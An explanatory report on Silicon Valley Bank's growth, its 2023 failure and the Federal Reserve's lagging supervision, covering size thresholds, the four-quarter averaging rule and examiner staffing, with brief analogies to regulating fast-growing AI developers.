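# How bank supervisors fell behind Silicon Valley Bank's growth, and how AI regulators could keep pace with fast-moving developers

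## How Silicon Valley Bank grew and who supervised it

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a commercial bank in Santa Clara, California, that served technology companies and their investors. It opened in 1983 and grew gradually for more than three decades, then tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits within two days. This was the third-largest bank failure in US history, according to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

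The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was SVB's main federal supervisor. Supervision means the continuing inspection of individual firms, as distinct from regulation, which means writing rules. Examiners had found weaknesses at SVB as early as 2018, but they had not completed any enforcement action over its liquidity and management when it failed. Anyone who oversees a firm that can triple in size in two years, whether a bank or an AI developer, faces a similar difficulty, because the firm changes faster than a yearly inspection routine can follow.

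SVB was the bank, and SVB Financial Group was the holding company that owned it. The bank held nearly all the group's assets (about $209 billion of $212 billion at the end of 2022), but supervisors rated the two separately and on different scales.

Supervisory records are normally confidential. After this failure the Federal Reserve released many of them, and several official bodies investigated.

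- The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct on 28 April 2023, at the request of Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote it in about six weeks, and in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* they caution that they had the benefit of hindsight.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at SVB and at Signature Bank of New York, which failed two days later. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023), a preliminary review, came out on the same day as the Federal Reserve's.
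- The Federal Reserve's inspector general, its internal watchdog, must by law investigate when a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The result was the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), published that September.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, reported in April 2023 on Signature Bank, which it had supervised. It blamed poor management and unrestrained growth, according to the Baker City Herald's *Federal Reserve Takes the Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023).
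- Starling, a consultancy, carried out a later review for the Federal Reserve, whose hiring of an outside firm the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reported in March 2026. Michelle Bowman (2026), in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, presented the first results on 18 September. The full report was not yet public at that point, and senators had already questioned the firm's independence in a June letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

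### A bank for venture capital

SVB's customers were mostly technology and life-science start-ups and the venture-capital funds that financed them. In October 2022 the company claimed to bank nearly half of all US venture-backed firms in those fields. Start-ups that raised money from investors or through a stock-market listing deposited it at SVB and then spent it on wages and operations. The bank's funding therefore rose and fell with the venture-capital market, which boomed in 2021 while interest rates were exceptionally low. Deposits grew from $103 billion in 2020 to $191 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve OIG.

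GAO put Silicon Valley Bank's total assets at $70 billion at the end of 2019 and $209 billion at the end of 2021, a rise of 198%. Over the same two years, the median assets of 19 peer banks rose by 33%. GAO chose peers that had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets at the end of 2022, so their median was already about $126 billion when Silicon Valley Bank's assets were $70 billion. A smaller bank can more easily grow by a large percentage, but that hardly accounts for a sixfold gap. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* also shows a large gap, with the holding company's assets growing by 271% from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, compared with 29% for the whole industry.

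SVB's deposits were unstable. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in each ownership category, and a start-up that keeps a year's payroll in one account is far above that limit. At the end of 2022, about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41% among US holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, excluding the most systemically important ones. Uninsured customers who doubt a bank have good reason to withdraw their money before others do, and SVB's customers shared investors and talked to one another. SVB's managers still assumed that customers would stay out of loyalty, and the Federal Reserve OIG concluded that supervisors seemed to have assumed the same.

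Most of the new money went into bonds. Securities made up 55% of the group's assets at the end of 2022 and loans only 35%, compared with 25% and 58% at its large peers. SVB bought US Treasury bonds and mortgage securities issued by government agencies, which are very unlikely to default. But the bonds were long-term, which exposed SVB to rising interest rates. A fixed-rate bond keeps paying its old rate after new bonds begin to pay more, so its market price falls when interest rates rise, and it falls further the longer the bond has left to run.

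Accounting rules let banks leave some falls in bond prices off their balance sheets. A bank may classify a bond as "held to maturity" if it has the intent and the ability to keep the bond until it is repaid, and it then records the bond at cost rather than market price. SVB's holdings in this class grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion in 2021. The classification also made the bonds harder to sell, because selling part of such a portfolio generally forces the bank to revalue all of it at market prices. SVB could sell its other bonds, which it classed as "available for sale", without that consequence.

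### Rising rates and the run

The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark interest rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. SVB's held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022, so as a rule of thumb they lost about 6% of their value for each percentage-point rise in the matching market rate. On a portfolio of nearly $100 billion, that is about $6 billion per point. The unrealised loss on these bonds, which is the loss SVB would have taken by selling them, grew from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, nearly as much as the bank's entire equity of $15.5 billion.

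SVB had partly protected itself with interest-rate hedges, contracts that gain value as rates rise and so offset part of the fall in bond prices. Federal Reserve staff told GAO that hedges had at one time cut the average duration of the bank's securities from four years to slightly under three. Management removed the hedges in 2022 because, according to the Federal Reserve OIG, it expected rates to fall again. The OIG called the removal a significant error and a red flag that supervisors should have heeded. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says management was also protecting short-term profits. SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its modelling assumptions about deposits, without reducing the risk.

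SVB could avoid realizing its paper losses as long as it did not have to sell the assets. But venture funding fell sharply in the second half of 2022 while start-ups kept spending. SVB covered the resulting outflow with loans from the wholesale market, which rose from $121 million in the first quarter of 2022 to $18.4 billion in October. From July, the holding company repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. Management set out to increase the bank's borrowing capacity but had not finished by March 2023. It also switched to less conservative test assumptions.

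Few outsiders were alarmed. On 1 March 2023 twelve share analysts rated the company a "buy", eleven a "hold" and one a "sell", and the credit-rating agencies' outlooks were generally stable. Its main capital ratio, 12% of risk-weighted assets, was higher than the 10% average of its large peers, partly because the ratio excluded the losses on its bonds. But short sellers, who bet that the share price would fall, had been increasing their positions since April 2022.

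On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of available-for-sale securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The same day Silvergate, a bank known for its digital-asset customers, said that it would wind itself down. Depositors took SVB's announcement as a sign of distress, and on 9 March they withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. The bank expected requests for a further $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the total to roughly 85% of deposits. The Federal Reserve cites estimates that depositors withdrew about $10 billion over 8 days from Wachovia and $19 billion over 16 days from Washington Mutual, both of which failed in 2008.

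SVB could not borrow enough to meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve lends to banks against collateral through its discount window, but SVB had not tested its access in 2022 and did not have enough collateral ready. California's bank regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Two days later the US Treasury approved an exception to the usual rules so that the FDIC could also cover uninsured depositors. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20 billion and later at $16.1 billion.

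Whether social media sped up the run remains in dispute. The Federal Reserve's staff wrote in 2023 that social media appeared to have fuelled it. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reported that Charles River Associates, a consulting firm whose analysis Bowman presented alongside Starling's findings, concluded that social media had not triggered the run. The firm also found no evidence that social media had sped it up, since most of the posts came after the failure already looked inevitable. Both accounts emphasize the concentration of uninsured deposits, which is the safer part of the explanation and something supervisors could have measured years earlier.

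### Who inspected the bank

Bank supervisors judge whether a bank's directors and managers are controlling its risks, and press for changes if not. Several authorities shared this work at SVB.

The Federal Reserve Board, in Washington, writes the rules and designs the inspection programmes. It delegates the inspection of individual firms to twelve regional Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco was responsible for both SVB and its holding company. Reserve Banks formally decide the ratings, but the Federal Reserve acknowledged that in practice they agreed the ratings of large firms with the Board's staff, who also graded the Reserve Banks' performance each year. Reserve Banks also needed approval from the Board's staff to take enforcement action against firms with more than $100 billion in assets.

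California chartered SVB, so the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation supervised it too. State and federal examiners conducted most examinations of the bank together and issued its ratings jointly. The San Francisco Reserve Bank inspected the holding company. The FDIC insured the deposits but was not the bank's primary federal supervisor.

Examiners monitor a bank continuously by meeting its managers, reading its internal risk reports and following its financial data throughout the year. They also conduct examinations, which are inspections with a defined scope and a written result. A full-scope examination covers the whole bank and generally takes place at least once every twelve months. A target examination covers a single subject, such as liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand). A horizontal examination puts the same questions to several banks to compare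 their answers.

When examiners find a weakness, they issue a supervisory finding, a written demand that the bank fix it. The Federal Reserve has two grades of finding. A "matter requiring attention" (MRA) gives the bank a reasonable period to fix the problem, while a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA) is urgent and goes to the bank's board of directors. If the bank does not respond adequately, supervisors can take enforcement action. Informal action includes the memorandum of understanding (MOU), in which the bank agrees in writing to correct stated problems. Formal action includes cease-and-desist orders and fines. Escalation means any step that makes oversight more intensive or its demands more forceful, such as a finding, a lower rating, an MOU or a transfer to a stricter programme.

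### Portfolios and ratings

How closely the Federal Reserve watches a firm depends largely on the firm's size. It sorts firms into supervisory portfolios and inspects the firms in each portfolio under the same programme and at similar intensity. The regional portfolio (officially Regional Banking Organizations, or RBO) covers US firms with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. The large-bank portfolio (Large and Foreign Banking Organizations, or LFBO) covers US firms with $100 billion or more, as well as foreign banks. The eight US banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system have a separate programme. Until July 2018, the threshold between the regional and large-bank portfolios was $50 billion.

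In the regional portfolio, a Reserve Bank names one official as the central point of contact. A scoring model that combines financial data with examiners' judgement helps to decide how many hours each bank needs, with fewer for low-risk banks. In the large-bank portfolio, the Reserve Bank assigns a dedicated supervisory team to each firm, relies more on continuous monitoring, adds yearly horizontal reviews of capital, liquidity and cybersecurity, and discusses its ratings with a committee that compares firms across the country. Large firms must also meet enhanced prudential standards, which are stricter rules on capital, liquidity, stress testing and risk management that phase in after a firm crosses the threshold.

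SVB itself received a CAMELS rating, the confidential score that federal supervisors give every insured bank. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) and also give the bank an overall score, which is based on judgement rather than an average. A 2 is satisfactory and a 3 is less than satisfactory.

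The holding company's rating system changed with its portfolio. Below $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve uses the RFI scale, which also runs from 1 to 5 and covers risk management, financial condition and the impact of the group's other businesses on the bank. Above $100 billion, it uses the large financial institution (LFI) rating, which has no overall score. Examiners grade capital, liquidity, and governance and controls separately as "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations", "Deficient-1" or "Deficient-2". A firm with a single deficient grade is no longer "well managed" in law, and a Deficient-1 creates a presumption that an informal enforcement action will follow.

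This was the system up to 2023. The Federal Reserve has since begun restructuring its supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*.

### Assets and supervision, 2018 to 2023

The timeline below shows the bank's size alongside the steps its supervisors took. The year-end asset totals come from GAO and cover only the bank. The supervisory dates come from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Reserve OIG.

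The Federal Reserve says Silicon Valley Bank moved to the large-bank portfolio in February 2021. The inspector general and GAO put the move in the second quarter of that year, when the holding company's average assets over four consecutive quarters reached $100 billion, the legal threshold for stricter standards. The regional examiners stayed on until July to finish their ratings. GAO dates the 2022 downgrade to 30 June, but the formal letter to the bank went out on 17 August.

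| Date | Bank's total assets | Supervisory event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | | Board raises the entry point of the large-bank portfolio from $50bn to $100bn |
| End of 2018 | $56bn | Annual examination under way; the report of March 2019 rates the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| End of 2019 | $70bn | Annual examination under way; the report of April 2020 repeats those ratings |
| From March 2020 | | Pandemic pause; regional examiners cancel five target examinations of SVB |
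| End of 2020 | $114bn | Annual examination under way; the report of May 2021 repeats the ratings again |
| February 2021 | | Holding company enters the large-bank portfolio; examiners issue urgent findings on information technology and tell the bank to expect an enforcement action, which they later drop |
| March 2021 | | San Francisco asks for 12 more staff to supervise the firm |
| June 2021 | | Holding company's four-quarter average reaches $100bn; San Francisco picks the head of the new team |
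| July 2021 | | Regional examiners give the holding company a last satisfactory rating |
| 2 November 2021 | | Six findings on liquidity management, two of them MRIAs |
| End of 2021 | $209bn | First large-bank ratings deferred by six months |
| 31 May 2022 | | Three MRIAs, on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit |
| July 2022 | | Enhanced prudential standards begin to apply to the holding company |
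| 17 August 2022 | | Bank downgraded to 3 overall, 3 for management and 2 for liquidity; holding company rated Deficient-1 for governance and controls; supervisors announce a planned MOU |
| 15 November 2022 | | MRA on the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk |
| End of 2022 | $209bn | MOU still in draft; 31 findings open |
| February 2023 | | Staff name SVB to the Board as an example of a bank at risk from rising rates |
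| 10 March 2023 | | California closes the bank; MOU still in draft |

The ratings lagged behind the bank's growth by more than the dates of the letters suggest. In mid-2021 the new team inherited a satisfactory rating based on examination work from the previous autumn, when the bank was about half the size it reached by the end of 2021. That rating stayed in force until August 2022, when SVB had been a $200 billion bank for at least eight months.

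## Setting the size at which supervision intensifies

Until 2018 the Federal Reserve treated firms more strictly once they had $50 billion in assets, about what SVB held at the start of that year. Congress and the Federal Reserve Board then raised the threshold to $100 billion, which SVB did not reach until the end of 2020. Even then, the stricter rules did not apply immediately, because the legal test averages a firm's assets over four quarters and most of the rules gave a firm a year or more to prepare after it met the test.

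### From $50 billion to $100 billion

After the financial crisis of 2008–09, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Federal Reserve Board to write enhanced prudential standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The Board issued its main rule in 2014. SVB was about to become subject to that rule when the law changed. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, regional examiners and SVB's managers had already begun to discuss moving the bank to the large-bank portfolio.

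The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 raised the general threshold for the enhanced standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets and let the Board decide whether to apply them to firms between $100 billion and $250 billion. On 2 July 2018 the Board gave SVB's holding company extra time to comply with some of the old requirements, but four days later a public statement on the new law made that extension irrelevant.

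The same month, the Board raised the entry point of its large-bank portfolio from $50 billion to $100 billion. The 2018 law dealt with the rules that firms must follow, but the Board chose to align its portfolios, which it uses to organise inspections, with the new thresholds. The Federal Reserve estimated that this decision delayed heightened supervision of SVB by at least three years. The discussions about a transition lapsed, and SVB's managers did not draw up a plan to prepare for the enhanced standards. A Board official told the Federal Reserve OIG that supervision in the enlarged regional portfolio became more "small bank like", because examiners treated a bank with $95 billion in assets the same as one with $10 billion.

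In October 2019 the Board finished the tailoring rule, which sorts large firms into four categories. Size is the main criterion, but the rule also counts cross-border activity, off-balance-sheet exposure, non-bank assets and short-term wholesale funding (borrowing from financial markets that a firm must soon repay). SVB fell into Category IV, the least demanding. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, its staff also put SVB in their lowest planning group, which gave it fewer examination resources than other large banks.

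The Federal Reserve compared the rules that SVB faced when it failed with those it would have faced if the law and the Board's rules had not changed. The comparison includes requirements for capital plans, in which a firm projects its capital over the next nine quarters in both normal and stressed conditions, and supervisory stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve itself estimates a firm's losses in a hypothetical recession.

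| Requirement | Rules SVB faced | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Capital plan | First due April 2022 | First due April 2019 |
| Supervisory stress test | Every two years, first in 2024 | Every year, first in 2020 |
| Company-run stress tests | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Quarterly, from July 2022 | Monthly |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Not yet in force in March 2023 | In force in full |
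| Losses on available-for-sale bonds | Firm could leave them out of its capital ratio | Reduced the capital ratio |

The last two requirements applied to firms with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, rather than at the $50 billion line. SVB had passed the foreign-exposure threshold in the second quarter of 2020.

### The four-quarter average

Under the tailoring rule, a firm becomes subject to the enhanced standards when its average assets over four consecutive quarters reach $100 billion. Averaging keeps one unusual quarter from moving a firm into or out of the standards. But when a firm is growing steadily, its average is lower than its current size.

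The size of this lag follows from the growth rate. Suppose that a firm's assets double every D months. Its assets one quarter ago were then r times today's, where r = 2^(−3/D). Two quarters ago they were r² times today's, and three quarters ago r³ times. If the firm now has assets A, the four-quarter average is A(1 + r + r² + r³)/4. The average reaches the threshold T when

A = 4T / (1 + r + r² + r³)

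If assets double every 12 months, r is about 0.84 and the sum in brackets is about 3.14, so when the firm's average reaches the threshold, its current assets are 1.27 times the threshold. The firm takes 12 × log₂(1.27) months, or slightly more than four, to grow from the threshold to that size.

| Time for assets to double | Assets when the average reaches $100bn | Lag behind actual size |
|---|---|---|
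| 5 years | $105bn | 4.4 months |
| 2 years | $113bn | 4.3 months |
| 1 year | $127bn | 4.2 months |
| 6 months | $156bn | 3.9 months |

The lag in months hardly depends on growth, because the four readings are always four and a half months old on average. But a faster-growing firm changes more in that time. A bank that doubles in five years is only $5 billion over the line when the rule applies to it, compared with $56 billion for a bank that doubles in six months.

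SVB was growing fast enough to double in about a year. Its deposits rose by 17.5% in the second quarter of 2021 (SVB Financial Group, 2021), a pace that would double them in about 13 months. Its assets rose from $113.8 billion at the end of 2020 to about $161 billion in June 2021, which implies doubling in 12 months. At that rate, the formula predicts that the average would reach $100 billion four months after the bank's assets did, when the bank had about $127 billion. The Federal Reserve OIG found that the bank first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020 but that the average did not reach it until six months later, in June 2021, when SVB was 1.6 times as large as the threshold.

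Part of the difference arises because supervisors can check the average only when a quarter ends. This adds at most three months, which would raise the ratio to no more than 1.5. The rest may be a filing delay. If the bank grew smoothly between the published totals, its four-quarter average was about $110 billion by the end of March 2021. It therefore probably met the test on its March figures, which regulators would have received only in the following quarter.

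SVB made many of its riskiest investments while the average was catching up. The held-to-maturity bonds on which it later had its largest unrealised losses grew from $16.6 billion at the end of 2020 to $41.2 billion at the end of March 2021, according to SVB Financial Group. They reached $60 billion by the end of June and $98 billion by the end of the year, so more than half of the year's growth came before the official date on which SVB met the legal test.

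### February or June 2021

The Federal Reserve dates SVB's move to the large-bank portfolio to February 2021 and its inspector general dates it to June, mainly because the Federal Reserve was applying two tests. It defines the portfolio by total assets, and SVB's accounts for the end of 2020 were the first year-end accounts to show more than $100 billion. The enhanced standards depend on average total assets. The February move is therefore best read as an administrative reassignment, with the legal obligations starting in June. The Federal Reserve's account is not entirely consistent, though, because it attributes the February move to the tailoring rule, which uses the average. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, discussing that spring's examination report on the bank, still describes the firm as "approaching" the threshold.

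Large-bank examiners took over in July 2021. Before that, the regional team inspected the holding company from 5 to 16 April, using the accounts for the end of 2020. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2021) sent out the report, which rated the company satisfactory, on 9 July. By then the accounts were six months old, and the bank had grown by about 40% since the end of 2020.

### A sudden change of supervisor and a slow change of rules

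Federal Reserve staff described the move between portfolios as a "cliff effect" because all of the more intensive programme began at once when a bank crossed the size threshold. SVB was the first bank to make this move since the Board adopted the enhanced standards, according to the Federal Reserve OIG, and the Board had no guidance on how to manage it. Most of the planning and recruitment happened after the transfer, and the new team was not complete until August 2022.

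The rules took effect much more slowly. SVB began sending monthly liquidity reports in January 2022 and had to submit its first capital plan that April. The liquidity standards applied from July 2022, about a year after the company met the legal test. They required quarterly internal stress tests and enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of stressed outflows.

The supervisory stress test would have taken the longest to reach SVB. A firm that meets the threshold by 30 September becomes subject to the test on 1 January of the second calendar year afterwards, which for SVB was January 2023. But the Board tests Category IV firms only in even-numbered years, so SVB's first test would have come in 2024. Any extra capital requirement that followed would have started in October 2024, more than three years after SVB met the threshold and 19 months after it failed.

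SVB set off a second trigger in December 2022, when its average short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion. This subjected it to a reduced version of the liquidity coverage ratio, which it would have had to meet from the fourth quarter of 2023. Both triggers gave firms time to adjust, which is reasonable if risks build up gradually, but SVB's deposits were already falling during the transition periods.

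Raising the threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion delayed the stricter requirements by about three years. The averaging rule delayed them by about half a year, and the transition periods by one to three years. Shortening the averaging period alone would have made little difference, because most of the requirements would still have taken another year to apply.

### The fear of applying large-bank rules early

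Examiners could have started to prepare SVB before it reached the threshold. One reason they did not, according to staff who spoke to the Federal Reserve, was that policymakers and senior leaders at the Board were concerned that supervisors would "pull forward" the enhanced standards to banks still too small for them. One person told the Federal Reserve OIG of a constant "tug of war" between the industry and supervisors over how early to prepare a firm. A Board official took the 2018 law as a message to reduce the burden on banks and to supervise those below $100 billion much less intensively than those above it.

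The principle behind this concern is sound. A supervisor who enforces a rule against a firm it does not cover ignores a decision that belongs to lawmakers, and firms cannot plan if officials change the threshold informally. The OIG accepted that examiners should not have held SVB to the enhanced standards early.

However, examiners did not need the enhanced standards to ask more of a growing bank. The Federal Reserve's guidance for institutions below $100 billion already called for risk management to become more sophisticated as they grew. Assessing whether a bank is ready for future rules is also different from penalising it for not meeting them. SVB hired a consultant in 2020 to assess its readiness, while the Federal Reserve planned its own readiness reviews for the second half of 2021, when the bank was already far above $100 billion. One Reserve Bank official told the OIG that simply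 pointing out when a bank was far from ready could be useful.

### What the earlier rules would have shown

The strongest evidence that the higher threshold mattered is an estimate of SVB's liquidity coverage ratio, which Federal Reserve staff calculated from the firm's monthly reports. This ratio compares the assets a firm can quickly turn into cash with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress, and the full rule requires at least 100%. SVB would have been below 100% in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, with a low of 73% in September. Its ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion in liquid assets, and about 83% in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. SVB would have passed in all twelve months under the reduced ratio it was due to face in late 2023.

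According to the estimate, SVB would have breached the earlier rule, and supervisors could hardly have attributed the breach to a difference of judgement. SVB would also have had to publish the ratio every quarter, so depositors and investors could have seen the weakness. The staff thought the true gap was probably larger, since banks usually hold a margin above the minimum.

It does not show that SVB would have survived. An extra $14 billion would have covered a third of the withdrawals on the first day of the run and about a tenth of the total the bank expected over two days. Federal Financial Analytics (2023), a consultancy, noted that the ratio would not have reached a high-risk range because of how the rule treats uninsured deposits. The rule is based on only some depositors leaving within a month, whereas most of SVB's tried to leave within two days. SVB would also have passed the other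 planned liquidity measure, the net stable funding ratio, which checks a firm's funding over one year.

The capital rules would have helped even less. Counting the losses on available-for-sale bonds would have cut the main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% that a bank needs to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. The much larger loss on held-to-maturity bonds would have stayed out of the ratio under either set of rules.

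An earlier stress test might have missed the danger too. The Congressional Research Service (2023) pointed out that the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates on government bonds, while SVB's problem was rising rates.

All these estimates also apply the old rules to a balance sheet that SVB built under the new ones. Under the old rules, SVB might have held more cash, raised capital or bought different bonds, or it might have limited its foreign exposure to stay outside the strictest requirements. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quoted the Federal Reserve's review, which concluded that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objected that the review should have blamed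 inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises instead of the 2018 changes.

The estimates give fairly good support to the narrower claim that, under the earlier threshold, SVB would have faced large-bank scrutiny from about 2018, years before it bought most of the bonds that later lost value. How supervisors would have used those extra years is much less certain, because when SVB began failing an internal liquidity test in July 2022, under the lighter rules, they treated the shortfall as an operational problem.

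### Keeping the line and preparing before it

Size thresholds have several advantages. Banks already report their assets every quarter, so a firm and its supervisor can usually agree on whether it has crossed the threshold. A firm can also anticipate crossing it and budget for the change. Supervisors can spend their limited time on the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and small banks avoid costs that would burden them more heavily. Laws that set thresholds for AI developers by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, have a similar appeal.

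But total assets are a poor measure of how easily a bank can fail. A $90 billion bank with thousands of insured household accounts is much safer than one the same size with SVB's deposits. A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Adding more criteria can solve some of these problems, but it makes the rules harder to apply. Under the tailoring rule, according to the Federal Reserve, both SVB and its supervisors spent considerable effort working out which rules applied and when.

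Supervision could also intensify when a bank grows quickly. SVB's assets grew about 25% in 2019 and 63% in 2020. Using year-end figures, a trigger at 40% annual growth would have fired at the end of 2020, no earlier than the size threshold. A 20% trigger would have fired a year earlier, but it would also catch banks that grow through an ordinary merger. The Federal Reserve suggested in 2023 that policymakers could consider higher capital or liquidity buffers, or limits on activities, for banks that grow rapidly.

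Supervisors could also use forecasts to decide when to start hiring, though forecasts are a weak basis for a legal duty because a firm can dispute them or understate its own projected growth. In late 2020, SVB's managers expected further growth and were planning to buy a wealth-management business, so it was easy to predict that the bank would cross the threshold.

A preparatory band below the threshold would be simpler. One Reserve Bank official suggested to the Federal Reserve OIG that large-bank specialists could join the regional examiners when a growing bank reaches $75 billion. If a firm doubles in size every D months, the band must start at T × 2^(−L/D) to give L months of notice before the firm reaches the threshold T. For a bank that doubles every year, a $75 billion band gives only five months, and a full year's notice would require starting at $50 billion, the old threshold. SVB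 grew more slowly in 2020 and probably passed $75 billion around March of that year, about nine months before it reached $100 billion and 15 months before it met the legal test. That is about as long as the Federal Reserve later needed to complete the new team. However, the pandemic pause on examinations also began in March 2020, so the specialists might not have been able to inspect much.

A band like this need not impose any large-bank rules early. The Federal Reserve controls its own staffing, so it could start preparing based on a growth forecast or when a bank reached $75 billion, while the bank's legal duties still started at $100 billion. The Federal Reserve suggested the idea of a "portfolio entrance exam" for fast-growing firms, together with an explicit plan for each firm that moves between portfolios. The Federal Reserve OIG recommended joint reviews by regional and large-bank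 examiners and a timeline for forming the new team. The Board agreed and promised guidance by the end of 2024.

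## Assigning examiners to a firm that is growing

Preparing a bank to cross a threshold takes examiners' time, and the Federal Reserve cut the time it spent on SVB in the years when preparation would have helped most. Its examiners worked fewer hours on the bank in 2019 than in 2018, and fewer again in 2020, while the bank's assets doubled. The hours rose only after SVB moved to a different supervisory portfolio, and the Federal Reserve then took more than a year to fill the new team.

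### Who decides how many examiners a bank gets

Examiners work for the twelve Reserve Banks, but a Reserve Bank cannot hire more of them on its own when a local bank grows. In 2017 the Federal Reserve adopted a budget approach that required trade-offs between its business lines and shifted money towards what its leaders saw as strategic priorities. A Reserve Bank that wanted more people for supervision needed the Board's Division of Supervision and Regulation to endorse the request.

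The Federal Reserve found that its supervision headcount fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Assets per supervisor therefore rose by about 41%. That figure overstates the increase in workload, because the asset total includes inflation and a loan does not take longer to inspect when prices rise. Still, the decline reversed the steady growth in headcount from 2009 to 2016, after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve said that it could not easily quantify the effect on SVB.

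While SVB was in the regional portfolio, the San Francisco Reserve Bank gave it a central point of contact and three or four dedicated staff, who borrowed colleagues for particular examinations. Many of the people the Federal Reserve OIG interviewed thought the team was understaffed and lacked experience. The borrowed examiners generally came from a pool that inspected community and regional banks, and people who knew mostly smaller banks were less likely to notice some weaknesses that matter at a large one. When the Board extended the regional portfolio to banks with up to $100 billion in assets, it gave these examiners no extra training or guidance for the larger firms.

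### A model built for small banks

In June 2019 the Board introduced Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR), a process for deciding how much examination a bank needs. It applied to state member banks (state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, as SVB did) with less than $100 billion in assets, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Enhances Risk-Focused Exams for Community and Regional Banks*.

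BETR uses a set of models and surveillance data to place each of a bank's activities in a low, moderate or high risk tier. An activity is low-risk if the models predict few bad outcomes even in unfavourable markets. The tier leads to a recommended number of examination hours for that activity and determines which examination procedures to use. Examiners are supposed to check the result against what they know about the bank.

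The idea is reasonable because a Reserve Bank has a limited number of examiners, and the hours they spend on a sound, simple bank leave fewer for a troubled one. A common model also makes it harder for one Reserve Bank to be much more demanding than another.

BETR's recommendation for SVB was 4,870 hours in 2019 and 3,920 hours in 2020. Credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay, accounted for 3,920 of those hours in 2019 and 2,880 in 2020. Liquidity accounted for 50 hours each year, about 1% of the total and little more than one week's work for one person.

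Yet in the March 2019 report, examiners had already described SVB's funding as concentrated and potentially volatile, and had issued a finding on how the bank managed that liquidity risk. They also gave SVB the top rating for liquidity, because it had plenty of cash and easy access to funding. A model that relies on financial data would probably have rated SVB's liquidity just as favourably, since the weakness lay in who the depositors were and how the bank planned for their departure.

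Board and Reserve Bank staff gave the OIG several reasons why BETR did not suit a bank like SVB. A Board official said that the Federal Reserve had developed the model only for community banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, and had back-tested it only on them. The back-test used data from the period of the 2008 crisis to check whether the model would have picked out the banks that later got into trouble. The Federal Reserve could not do the same for regional banks because there were too few of them. Elsewhere in its report, the OIG describes BETR as designed for banks below $50 billion. SVB was above both limits by the time the Board introduced the model.

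The shortage of cases is hard to fix. There are thousands of small banks, and enough of them fail in a crisis to train a statistical model, but only a few dozen banks are SVB's size, and almost none have similar customers. Other staff objected that BETR made no sense for banks with concentrated business models and did not allow for examination work outside the usual list.

### The hours spent on SVB

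The regional examiners worked well over the model's recommended hours. The table combines the hours reported by the OIG with the year-end assets published by GAO. It leaves out 2021, when the firm changed portfolio partway through the year.

| Year | Bank's assets | Hours recommended by BETR | Hours spent | Hours spent per $1bn of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $70bn | 4,870 | 7,919 | 113 |
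| 2020 | $114bn | 3,920 | 6,872 | 60 |
| 2022 | $209bn | None (BETR no longer applied) | 24,719 | 118 |

If a full-time examiner works about 1,800 hours a year, the regional team had the equivalent of slightly more than four full-time examiners in 2019 and slightly fewer than four in 2020. The large-bank team had the equivalent of about 14 in 2022.

Examiners exceeded the recommended hours by 63% in 2019 and 75% in 2020, but the excess was about 3,000 hours in both years. The recommendation fell by 950 hours from 2019 to 2020, and the hours examiners actually spent fell by 1,047. This is the pattern one would expect if managers started from the model's figure and added a fixed allowance for a difficult bank, though two years are too few to prove it, and the pandemic also reduced hours in 2020.

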